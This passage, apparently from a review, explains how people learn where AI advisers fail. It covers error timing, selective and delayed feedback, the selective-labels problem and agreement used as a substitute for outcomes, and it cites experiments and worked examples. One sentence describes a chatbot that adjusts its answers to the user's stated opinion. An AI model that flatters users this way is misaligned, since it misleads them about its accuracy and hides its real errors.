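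Leffrang and colleagues measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final forecast − initial forecast| / |advice − initial forecast|

A weight of 0 means a participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. From the first round to the second, the weight changed by about the same amount for the algorithm as for the expert. From the second round to the last, it rose by about 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert. Participants therefore were not especially averse to the algorithm after its bad start, and came to use its advice more than the expert's.

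This result is weak evidence against algorithm aversion. The estimated difference immediately after the error was 0.01, with a 95% range from roughly −0.26 to 0.28. That range is wide compared with the average weight in the experiment, 0.36, so a large aversion could have gone undetected. The later difference was also uncertain, and was significant at the 5% level only after adjusting for participants' initial expectations.

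The experiments also differed in ways that could explain the results. Leffrang and colleagues' participants did not begin with higher expectations of the algorithm than of the expert, so they had no special reason to be disappointed by it. The screen showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have made the first error look like an exception. The task, forecasting water levels, was objective, and people tend to accept algorithms more readily for objective tasks. Finally, participants could take some of the advice each time instead of choosing between the algorithm's forecast and their own, so they could keep using it cautiously while they saw whether it improved.

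### Early and late errors

Experiments seem to disagree about whether an AI's early errors reduce trust and reliance more than its late ones. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it recovered too. Indiana University's project summary *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* reports that early mistakes damage trust more than later ones. But in a student study from the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, and relied on it equally in both cases.

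*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conflict in research on robots. In the paper's own experiment, 364 people in the role of military operators or social media moderators watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI either made no error or raised one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The researchers also varied how serious the false alarm was. Both timing and seriousness affected trust, and Freel and colleagues warn that designers could manipulate users by making a sequence end well.

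Part of the conflict probably comes from researchers measuring trust at different times. Suppose two users start by expecting 90% accuracy, then see 14 recommendations, one of which is wrong. The first user is an ideal learner with S = 10, and the second has a fixed learning rate of 10%.

| Measure | Error comes first | Error comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner: drop right after the error | 8 points | 4 points |
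| Ideal learner: expectation at the end | 92% | 92% |
| Fixed learning rate: drop right after the error | 9 points | 10 points |
| Fixed learning rate: expectation at the end | 95% | 88% |

Even an ideal learner reacts more strongly to early outcomes, so a larger drop in trust after early errors is not a sign of bias. By the end, the timing of errors affects trust only for the user with a fixed learning rate. Researchers who ask for one rating at the end, as Freel and colleagues did, can therefore find that late errors matter more, while those who compare trust just before and after each error can find that early errors do.

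Unlike Kahr and colleagues, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* reports that trust recovered very slowly in a betting game after the AI's stated confidence was misleading on only a few answers. Such errors may damage trust for longer because they also give users a reason to doubt the AI's stated confidence in later answers.

The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model made an error while answering trivia questions. Participants' overall trust in the model recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable each answer was. Some continued to distrust the model even though its later answers were accurate.

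### How well human difficulty predicts AI errors

Whether projection misleads users depends on how closely an AI's errors match what people find difficult. In the GPT-3.5 maths data, the two were almost unrelated, but more recent studies usually find a partial link.

*HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation between human and model performance was 0.52 overall and 0.47 for GPT-5, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both. With only 19 combinations, the true overall value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also compares performance on whole tasks, so it doesn't show whether people and models fail on the same cases within a task.

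*The Shared Word* (2026) made a finer comparison, using Dutch word puzzles that were each attempted by three people. Models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people had missed and 47% of those that all three had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. A user who avoided using it on puzzles that people find hard would miss out on many correct answers.

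In some tasks, the cases people find hard are not always the ones where an AI fails. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results from studies in which AI models marked schoolchildren's short answers. How closely human markers agreed on a question did not reliably predict how closely the AI's marks matched theirs. People disagree when an answer or the marking scheme is ambiguous, while AI models often have trouble with children's spelling. A teacher who checked the AI's marks only on ambiguous questions could miss many of its errors.

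How hard a task is for people is therefore often a reasonable first guess at how likely the AI is to fail on it, but it is a poor substitute for seeing whether the AI's recommendations were right. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. A user who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the mistakes projection causes, but she would need to see more outcomes to learn where the AI fails. The less closely the AI's errors turn out to follow human difficulty, the sooner a user should give up that first guess.

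### When a strange error is good evidence

A user could reasonably argue that strange errors deserve extra attention. If an AI fails at something any competent person could do, it may have a weakness nobody suspected.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI has a hidden weakness that makes it wrong 90% of the time on cases like the one a user has just seen. Without the weakness, it would be wrong on 2% of the cases people find easy and 50% of the cases they find hard. After a failure on an easy case, the probability of a hidden weakness rises from 5% to 70%. After a failure on a hard case, it rises only to 9%, because an AI without the weakness would often fail on hard cases too.

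The argument depends on the AI otherwise being reliable on easy cases. If it would be wrong 20% of the time regardless of difficulty, as GPT-3.5 was on the maths problems, a failure raises the probability to 19% whether the case was easy or hard.

Recent models do have weaknesses that people could not predict from what they find hard themselves. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles about finding words that met spelling rules. More than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", which both contain a double consonant, but the models missed each word 98% of the time. The models also agreed more with each other about which puzzles were hard than any of them did with people, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

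*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found another such weakness in Japanese quizzes. Models were much less accurate when the answer had no Wikipedia entry of its own, while people did about as well on these questions as on others. A user who saw a model fail one of these questions might find the error absurd, but she could use the pattern to decide which other answers to check.

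In these examples, a strange error is much better evidence of a specific weakness than of the AI being bad in general. The parents who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food may have had some reason to think it often misunderstood questions, since they knew little about how it worked. But they had also seen it give three useful answers, and most of its answers to real users were useful too.

The best response to a strange error is usually to test similar cases. Someone who sees a model miss "loll" could try a few more words with double consonants and a few without. If the model misses most of the first group and finds most of the second, they have found a failure region and can keep using the model for everything else.

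## When users see outcomes only for advice they follow

Testing an AI on similar cases helps only if the user learns the right answers, and under selective feedback, whether she learns them depends on her own decision. A doctor who turns down a recommended biopsy never finds out whether the AI was right about the patient, and a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether it was right about him.

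A doctor and a judge who follow all of an AI's advice can each see only one kind of error. The doctor sees false alarms, because the patients the AI flags get biopsies, but not the cancers it misses, at least until they cause symptoms. The judge hears about the defendants the AI wrongly rated as safe, but never learns which of the detained ones were harmless, because she would have to reject the AI's advice and release them to find out. The doctor may conclude that her AI overestimates risk, and the judge that hers underestimates it, even if both AIs make the two kinds of error equally often.

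### A doctor who doubts a better machine

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analyse a doctor who supervises a machine without knowing whether it is better or worse than she is. For each patient she forms her own opinion, sees the machine's recommendation, and performs a biopsy if the two together make cancer likely enough. She updates her belief about the machine only after a biopsy, which de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

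They assume that when she and the machine disagree, she would always follow it if she knew it was the better kind, and always follow her own judgement if she knew it was the worse kind. They also assume that she makes the best choice for the patient in front of her, so she never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have cancer, and the doctor performs a biopsy whenever she thinks cancer is at least 10% likely. On her own, she correctly diagnoses 75% of patients with cancer and 75% of those without. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is, with 90% correct in each group, or worse, with 60%. When they disagree, she should follow the machine as long as she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be the better kind, and otherwise trust her own judgment.

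If a biopsy shows that the machine's recommendation was correct, the odds that the machine is the better kind rise by a factor of 1.5 (0.9/0.6), and if it shows that the recommendation was wrong, they fall by a factor of 4 (0.4/0.1).

De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this doctor with two simpler ones. One always follows her own judgement and only observes the machine's recommendations. Out of 100 patients, she performs biopsies on about 30, and a better machine is right for about 27 of them and wrong for about three. These results raise the odds that the machine is better almost 900-fold. Her biopsies test both its "biopsy" and "no biopsy" recommendations, so she always learns eventually whether it is better.

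The other doctor always follows the machine's recommendations. A better machine recommends about 18 biopsies per 100 patients, nine for people with cancer and nine for people without. The nine correct recommendations multiply the odds that she has the better machine by 38, but the nine false alarms divide them by 262,144, so she soon becomes almost certain that she has the worse one. The machine's 81 correct "no biopsy" recommendations would have outweighed the false alarms, but she never verifies them.

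Always following the machine therefore doesn't guarantee that she learns the truth. According to the proofs in the supplement to *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, it guarantees this for both kinds of machine only if the prevalence of the disease lies between two thresholds, which are about 28% and 70% with the accuracies in this example.

| How the doctor decides | If the machine is better than she is | If the machine is worse than she is |
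|---|---|---|
| Always by her own judgement | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| Always as the machine recommends | Concludes that it is worse if prevalence is below 28% | Concludes that it is better if prevalence is above 70% |
| By whichever she currently trusts more | Never makes up her mind if prevalence is below 28% | May conclude that it is better if prevalence is above 70% |

*At other prevalences she learns the truth in every row. The table assumes that she acts when the disease is at least as likely as its prevalence.*

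The last row describes the doctor who can overrule the machine. At 10% prevalence, her trust in a better machine rises and falls. While she trusts it, she sees too many of its false alarms, and her trust falls. Once her trust drops below 50%, she starts deciding for herself, which lets her check both kinds of recommendation, and her trust recovers. In the long run she follows her own judgment about 57% of the time and is right about 82% of patients, when she could have been right about 90%. Still, overruling the machine keeps her from the worse mistake of becoming certain that it is bad, as the doctor who always follows it does.

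The opposite failure, permanently trusting a poor machine, requires that the condition being treated is common. Suppose a surgeon can find out whether an operation was necessary only by operating, and 80% of the patients in her clinic need one. A machine that is right only 60% of the time will recommend 56 operations per 100 patients, of which 48 will be necessary. If she follows it, she sees those results but not the 32 patients who needed an operation and were missed. She may come to trust the machine permanently, although she could also doubt it early on and then learn that it is worse.

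### What the result depends on

These failures depend on the doctor ignoring every patient she doesn't verify. In the example, a better machine recommends a biopsy for 18 patients in 100 and a worse one for 42, so the number of recommendations alone is strong evidence of which machine she has. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who also considers how often the machine recommends a biopsy and how often it agrees with her always learns the truth. At 10% prevalence, giving this evidence more than about 31% of its proper weight would be enough. But she would need to know the prevalence and roughly how each kind of machine behaves, which few real users know.

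If the doctor gives each error she observes more than about 2.6 times the weight it deserves, she stops swinging back and forth and becomes certain that the better machine is worse. A moderate tendency to favour her own judgement when she decides does not change the pattern of success and failure.

The supplement also covers a machine that should share decisions with the doctor. If the machine recommends action freely, she should act only when both of them favour it. If it recommends action sparingly, she should act when either does. The first kind of machine is more likely to make both right and wrong recommendations to act, so the recommendations she verifies push her towards believing she has that kind. If she has the second kind, she may end up acting only when both favour it, even though one is enough, and this is certain to happen if the condition is rare enough.

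This model has only one kind of patient, so the doctor can learn how good the machine is but not where it fails. If she kept separate beliefs about low-risk and high-risk patients, she might keep doubting the machine on low-risk patients, where it was better than her, and come to trust it on high-risk patients, where it was worse. She would then be wrong about where the machine fails, even though she had correctly recorded every outcome she saw.

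Users can therefore keep overruling a good AI without any special dislike of machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), the business school's summary of the research, makes this point about algorithm aversion. The argument is mathematical, though, and doesn't show how many real overrides come from missing feedback.

### Dropping the AI after one failure

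A doctor who goes back to her own judgement still performs some biopsies and can compare the results with the AI's advice. But many users who give up on an AI stop asking it for advice, as participants could in Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-decision experiment, so they no longer see whether its advice is right.

Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options, and it can make people look afraid of risk or change when they are only learning from experience.

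Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on one kind of case, and users stop following its advice on those cases after its first mistake. The chance that it gets five cases in a row right is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so 67% of users will have stopped within five uses. On average, those who stopped saw the AI get 46% of their cases right. If they are right 70% of the time on their own, they will make about ten more mistakes per 100 cases than if they had kept following the AI, and they will no longer see the outcomes that could correct their view of it.

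Users who overestimate an AI keep following its advice, so they see its failures and can correct their belief. Among people who have used an AI for a while, a mistaken belief that it fails on some kind of case should therefore last longer than a mistaken belief that it succeeds.

More patient users would mostly avoid this trap. Suppose a user expects 90% accuracy with S = 10 and drops the AI only when her estimate falls below her own accuracy of 70%. She has about a 1% chance of stopping within five uses. But Denrell and March point out that slower learning also makes people persist with options that really are bad. If the AI were right only 40% of the time on these cases, she would use it about eight times before dropping it, compared with about two for someone who stops at the first failure. She would make roughly two extra mistakes as a result, which is worthwhile if she expects hundreds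 more such cases, but not if any single mistake could be a disaster.

### Outcomes missing from the records

Institutions face the same gap when they measure an AI's accuracy. This is called the selective labels problem, because the label (the true outcome) exists only for people who were selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives the examples of bail, where courts observe misconduct only by defendants they release, and credit, where lenders observe repayment only by people who got a loan. Accuracy calculated from such records may be too high in the cases that matter most.

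Say an AI rates 100 defendants as likely to reoffend. The judge detains 70 and releases 30, of whom 12 reoffend. The rating was right for 40% of the people she released. For the whole group, it could have been right for between 12% (if none of the detained defendants would have reoffended) and 82% (if all of them would have).

To narrow that range, analysts need an assumption about how the judge chose. They usually assume that, among defendants with the same recorded attributes, her choice was unrelated to who would reoffend. They can then give extra weight to released defendants of the kinds she rarely released. If she released half of the older defendants and a tenth of the younger ones, each released older defendant counts as two people and each released younger one as ten.

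This assumption is often doubtful, because judges also react to things that nobody records, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If the judge released the 30 defendants who seemed safest, the AI's rating was probably right for more than 40% of the whole group.

Some conclusions don't need the assumption. Liu and colleagues give a method that can sometimes find an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Such results help people choose between algorithms, but a judge can't use them to decide which recommendations to reject. She also can't use the AI's published accuracy to fill the gaps in her own experience if that figure comes from the same incomplete records.

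### What people assume about outcomes they never saw

The doctor in the model ignores unverified patients, but real people may not. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, tested how people learn to make decisions when they see only a biased selection of the outcomes. Participants who received selective feedback did no worse afterwards. They also reconstructed part of their experience from their general knowledge of the task, so what they learned was not just a record of the outcomes they saw.

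*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) reports three later experiments that compared different accounts of how people remember cases without feedback. The comparison used a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. The results also supported the idea that when people don't see the outcome of a case, they store the case with the outcome they expected.

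Whether filling in unseen outcomes helps a user learn about an AI depends on where her expectations come from. Suppose she expects 90% accuracy and gives that expectation the weight of ten observed outcomes (S = 10). She then sees one failure, which lowers her estimate to 82%. She rejects the AI's next ten recommendations and never learns whether they were right. If she fills in those outcomes using a well-founded belief that the AI is right about 80% of the time, her estimate stays at about 81%. But if she assumes that all ten were wrong because she wouldn't have rejected good advice, her estimate falls to 43%, a much larger drop than the one caused by the failure she saw.

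Neither study involved advice from an AI, so it's unclear which of these users is more typical. Selective feedback does leave people too pessimistic in some other settings, such as economic games where they decide whether to trust strangers. Those who see how a stranger responds only when they trust that stranger stay more cynical than those who always find out what the stranger would have done.

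### Rejecting advice again after rejecting it once

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) tracked how people who had just rejected an algorithm's advice responded to its next recommendation. In the main part of the experiment, 88 people played 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against human opponents. In each round they made a first choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their choice or switched. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's past moves.

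When the advice contradicted their first choice, participants rejected it about half the time. The table shows how often they rejected contradicting advice again in the next round.

| Result of the round | After accepting the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |
| All results | 26.0% | 71.9% |

Even people who had just rejected the advice and lost were more likely to reject it the next time than people who had just accepted it and lost.

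Part of this gap exists because some participants rejected advice more often than others throughout. Over all rounds, including those in which the algorithm agreed with the player, the odds of rejecting advice were 3.3 times as high after rejecting it and drawing as after accepting it and drawing. When Gill and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, the odds were 1.7 times as high. So rejecting advice seems to lead to more rejection, but the effect is smaller than the difference in raw percentages.

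Participants always saw the opponent's move and could tell how the advice they rejected would have turned out, so missing outcomes can't be the explanation. They seem to have used this information only when they lost. After rejecting advice and losing, they were less likely to reject the next advice if the algorithm's choice would have won. When they rejected advice and won, it made no detectable difference whether the algorithm's choice would have lost.

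Participants may also have had too little to learn from. Always accepting the advice would have raised their chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, or about two extra wins in 50 rounds, which is easy to miss when luck affects so many rounds. The experiment also had no describable kind of case on which the AI was clearly better than participants. People might react more to outcomes for rejected advice if there were one.

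### What it costs to see more outcomes

When the right answer becomes known whatever the user does, as with a weather forecast or a football result, an organisation can show her the outcome of every recommendation, including those she rejected. This requires little beyond her attention, and in the biopsy model it would be enough for her to learn the truth, whatever the prevalence. Huseyin Gurkan recommends this kind of "complete learning" in ESMT Berlin's summary. But nobody can show a judge what a detained defendant would have done, and people may give such outcomes little attention even when they see them, as the rock–paper–scissors players did.

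When people can learn whether a recommendation was right only by acting on it, someone has to act on cases that would otherwise stay unverified. Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate tests. PcMED Project's *Verification bias* explains that doctors and patients may not want an invasive procedure just to confirm a negative result, so researchers may verify only a random sample of the negative results.

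A random audit gives fair evidence only if the user gives each audited case the right weight. Suppose the doctor from the earlier example, who follows a better machine at 10% prevalence, also biopsies a random tenth of the 82 patients per 100 for whom it recommends no biopsy. Nearly all of these eight or so patients turn out to be healthy, as the machine indicated. If she counts each of them once, alongside the 18 patients with recommended biopsies, the false alarms still lower her trust. She would have to audit more than 28% of the 82 for her trust to rise. If she counts each audited patient ten times, because each represents ten patients, a 10% audit is enough to raise her trust on average, although it will fluctuate more.

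The machine misses only one cancer among those 82 patients, so she would perform about 82 extra biopsies for every missed cancer she found. An audit makes more sense when checking is easy and harmless, as when an editor looks up a random tenth of the citations that an AI marked as correct.

Trying the AI on low-stakes cases avoids most of the harm. A lawyer who gave up on an AI for one kind of contract could have it read ten expired ones and check its answers herself, which takes only her time. If it gets nine right, she has good reason to try it again on current ones. But low-stakes cases are often easier or more routine. If the AI fails only on long contracts with many amendments, she won't discover this by testing it on ten short ones, so the trial cases should have the features she suspects cause trouble.

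Testing an AI on old cases with known answers may leave the same gap. A hospital that uses its past biopsies has results only for patients whom a doctor thought worth testing. The AI may be accurate on those patients and still fail on the ones doctors usually send home.

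## When outcomes arrive late or never

A user can follow every recommendation and still not learn where an AI fails, because the results may come months later, go to somebody else, or never show whether the advice was right. Without that feedback, she has to judge the AI by other signs, such as how convincing it sounds or how often it agrees with her.

### Advice with and without outcomes

Four experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much it matters whether people see outcomes promptly. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser, usually an AI chatbot, which answer to argue for.

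On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, a mixed adviser did so twice, and an unhelpful adviser never did. On the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the AI's answer after a conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
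|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Participant was sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Participant was sure, and right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiment 1, students' reliance on the AI advisers changed as they saw outcomes. When the helpful adviser disagreed with them, students switched to its answer 80% of the time on the first question and 95% on the fourth. The share fell from 77% to 54% for the mixed adviser and from 56% to 35% for the unhelpful one. These changes are better evidence of learning than the percentages on any one question, because the advisers differed from the start partly because the helpful one argued for correct answers and the unhelpful one for wrong answers. On the fifth question,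 the share for the unhelpful adviser rose to 61%, probably because students were less sure of their own answers.

In Experiment 2, where students did not see outcomes, reliance showed no clear trend. Jones and colleagues ran the first two experiments at different times, so the students might have differed. Experiment 3 removed that problem by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. About half had conversations, and the others received only a one-line hint. Among those who had conversations, the adviser's record again affected reliance only when students saw the outcomes. The difference between 38% and 48% in the group without outcomes could easily be due to chance.

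The hints produced a similar pattern. When students saw outcomes, 25% accepted the helpful adviser's last hint and 6% accepted the unhelpful one's. When they didn't, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students could therefore learn from an adviser's record without a conversation, although conversations persuaded them more often overall.

Following an adviser can be reasonable even after it has been wrong four times in a row. In Experiment 1, students' average confidence on the fifth question implies that they thought their own answer was about 60% likely to be right. Suppose a student began by expecting the adviser to be 90% accurate, with S = 10. After four errors, she should still expect 64% accuracy. If she combines that with her 60% confidence in a different answer, the adviser's answer is 54% likely to be right, so she should narrowly prefer it. If she had started at 80%, she should keep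 her own answer. Jones and colleagues asked students for their opinions of the adviser only at the end, so it's hard to say how many of the 61% made a mistake.

Experiment 3 shows that learning only how often an AI is right can make users more likely to follow it when it is wrong. The adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, so every student who switched gave up a correct answer. With a helpful adviser, 67% of students who had seen its perfect record switched, compared with 38% of those who had seen no outcomes. The outcomes had given students good reason to trust the adviser but had not shown them what kind of question it would get wrong.

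Participants could not have learned which kinds of question the adviser tended to get wrong, because Jones and colleagues varied its overall accuracy and did not tie its errors to any kind of question. Their results show that people need outcomes to learn how reliable an AI is. Learning where it fails takes more evidence, so it is unlikely to be easier without outcomes, but these experiments did not test that.

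In Experiment 4, on the first question, adults recruited online accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with theirs. After four correct answers from the AI, they accepted it 90% of the time, which was not a clear increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and falls when people see errors. If so, a user who never sees outcomes would keep her high starting trust.

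She may also notice individual errors without changing her opinion of the AI. In Experiment 2, students often resisted wrong arguments on the first four questions, but they relied equally on both advisers on the fifth, which they knew less about. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Immediate feedback, combined with payment for correct answers, also reduced reliance on wrong AI answers in an experiment by Shaw and Nave, described in *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer without thinking it through. In their third study, 450 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. On six of them, participants could open a chat with ChatGPT, which randomly gave the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting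 one to others. Half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. The others got neither payment nor feedback.

| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected correct advice | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

*The first two rows cover only puzzles for which participants opened the chat.*

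Participants who received payment and feedback became much better at telling good advice from bad. But Shaw and Nave always gave the two together, so they could not separate the effects. The last row suggests that much of the improvement came from thinking harder about the puzzles, since these participants also did better on the one puzzle without AI. Because the AI's errors were random, participants could learn from feedback that it was often wrong, but not which puzzles it would get wrong. Even with payment and feedback, they accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

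### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

A user who sees no outcomes can still compare the AI's answers with her own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) used three experiments about speed dating to test whether people do this. Participants read a profile of two people who had met, predicted whether one of them wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer.

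In the first experiment, 301 people made 20 predictions of a kind that most people feel sure about, then ten that most people find difficult. Nobody learned whether any prediction was right. Lu and Yin designed three versions of the model, all 70% accurate on the first 20 profiles, to agree with the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of those profiles.

All three versions then gave identical advice on the ten difficult profiles. Participants followed this advice more often if the model had agreed with them more often earlier. When they initially disagreed with the model, participants who had seen the highest level of agreement switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the lowest, by about half a standard deviation. Participants also thought the version that agreed with them most was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

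Participants' preference for models that agreed with them was a poor guide to which model could help them. Most people's confident answers were wrong on six of the 20 profiles, and the model with 100% agreement repeated all six mistakes. Only the model with 40% agreement, which participants relied on least, was right on all six, though it was wrong on six others that people usually got right.

Agreement can be a good substitute for outcomes when the user's confident answers are usually right and the AI makes its errors independently of hers. For questions with two possible answers,

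agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is the user's accuracy on the cases she feels sure about. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong.

| Accuracy of the user's confident answers | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% |
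| 55% | 54% | 51% |

A user in the top row can soon tell the two AIs apart. One in the bottom row would need thousands of cases. She would also think the better AI was right only 54% of the time if she took agreement as a measure of its accuracy. The bottom row is realistic for some hard questions: in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. (The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that people found difficult.)

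Jones and colleagues also arranged the first four questions so that students could not tell helpful advisers from unhelpful ones by counting agreements. Every student had answered two of the questions correctly and two incorrectly in the early experiments, and every adviser agreed with two of the student's answers. This may explain why students learned so little without outcomes, whereas some earlier experiments had found that people could judge human advisers without them. In one of those earlier experiments, advisers estimated the years of historical events, and a wildly wrong date or a very wide range could reveal a bad adviser.

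Shared errors are a more serious problem than independent ones, because seeing more cases doesn't help. Two doctors trained at the same hospital may misread the same symptom in the same way, and an AI trained on their past decisions may copy the mistake. Each new case on which all three agree strengthens the doctors' trust in the AI. A chatbot that adjusts its answers to the user's stated opinion causes a similar problem. It may agree with the user almost every time, regardless of how accurate it would be if asked a neutral question.

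Agreement can also help a user locate a failure region, but only among cases she can judge herself. Suppose a doctor uses the classifier that is wrong for 30% of type A patients and 5% of type B patients. If she is right 95% of the time about both types, and her errors are independent of the classifier's, she would disagree with it on about 32% of type A patients and 10% of type B patients. This difference would suggest that the classifier is less accurate for type A. If she can judge only type B, however, she will see frequent agreement and may wrongly expect the same accuracy for type A. Lu and Yin warn about this kind of over-generalisation. Their participants relied more on a model that had agreed with them, whether its later advice was right or wrong.

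In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 profiles, either 50% or 80%. Participants then relied on the model more when its accuracy was higher, and earlier agreement had no consistent effect. So a single accuracy figure can correct a misleading impression from agreement, although it doesn't show where the model fails.

The third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model, again without showing outcomes. Confident disagreements reduced reliance if people had mostly agreed with the model on profiles they felt sure about, but made no clear difference if they had mostly agreed on profiles they were unsure about. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may not take an AI's obvious mistakes seriously enough. This result is less certain than the others because the groups differed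 in how often they agreed with the model. To make the groups comparable, Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the 402 participants.

### How delay interferes with learning

When outcomes come late, users may have forgotten the case or may not know which of several decisions caused the result. An ideal learner could still make full use of these outcomes. But even users with perfect records must handle many new cases before the first results arrive.

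Most evidence on forgetting comes from experiments in which people learn to sort objects into categories. In rule-based tasks, people can put the rule that separates the categories into words. In information-integration tasks, they must combine several features in a way that is hard to describe. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, found that delaying feedback reduced accuracy on the information-integration task but not on the rule-based one. People who got delayed feedback on the information-integration task more often tried to solve it with simple rules that didn't fit.

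In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues withheld the results until the end of each block of trials, then showed them grouped into positive and negative. People still learned the rule-based categories but could no longer learn the information-integration ones.

Users can put a failure region like Marvin's "small and circular" into words as a rule. If the same pattern holds for AI advice, a user could still find such a region when the results come late. She would have more trouble if an AI failed on scans with an overall look that she could recognise but not describe. She might also settle on a simple but wrong rule, such as "it fails on dark scans", and so override good advice.

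Delayed feedback can still hurt rule-based learning when the task places high demands on working memory, as Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009) found in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*. They attribute this partly to drift in the cut-offs that people keep in mind while waiting for feedback. A user who has learned to distrust an AI below 75% confidence might similarly remember the cut-off as 65% or 85% by the time she sees the next result.

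The harm from delay may also depend on what people see while they wait. In the Chinese study *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响* ("Effects of feedback delay and mask type on perceptual category learning"), a three-second delay reduced information-integration learning when a striped pattern filled the wait, but not when the screen was black. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The effect of feedback delay and feedback type on perceptual category learning*, also question whether such results show that people have separate learning systems. The other cases that a user of AI advice sees before a result comes back resemble the striped pattern. If interference causes most of the forgetting, seeing ten similar patients before the result could do more harm than a week with few patients.

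These experiments are only indirect evidence, because nobody in them received advice from an AI and the delays were much shorter than they are at work. After a month, a doctor may not remember the patient, so even a simple rule would be hard to find without a written record. That record would need to include the AI's recommendation and the features of the case as well as the final decision.

A user can't tell from a record which decision caused the result. In the naval game by Parakh and Feigh, players made up to seven decisions per game, each with advice from one AI on attack and another on defence. The final score reflected all of those decisions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

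Suppose a project depends on seven recommendations and fails if any of them is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 52% of such projects will fail. A failure raises the chance that any particular recommendation was wrong from 10% to only 19%, so a user who blames the most memorable one will usually blame a correct recommendation.

The user also needs far more evidence to find a failure region this way. With the classifier's error rates, a project of seven type B cases fails 30% of the time, and a project of six type B cases and one type A case fails 49% of the time. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, she would need about 107 projects of each kind, or about 1,500 recommendations in total. If she saw the result of each recommendation, about 32 cases of each type would be enough.

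In Parakh and Feigh's study, the AIs were poorly trained in the easy games and fully trained in the others, so players could win with bad advice and lose with good advice. Players changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones.

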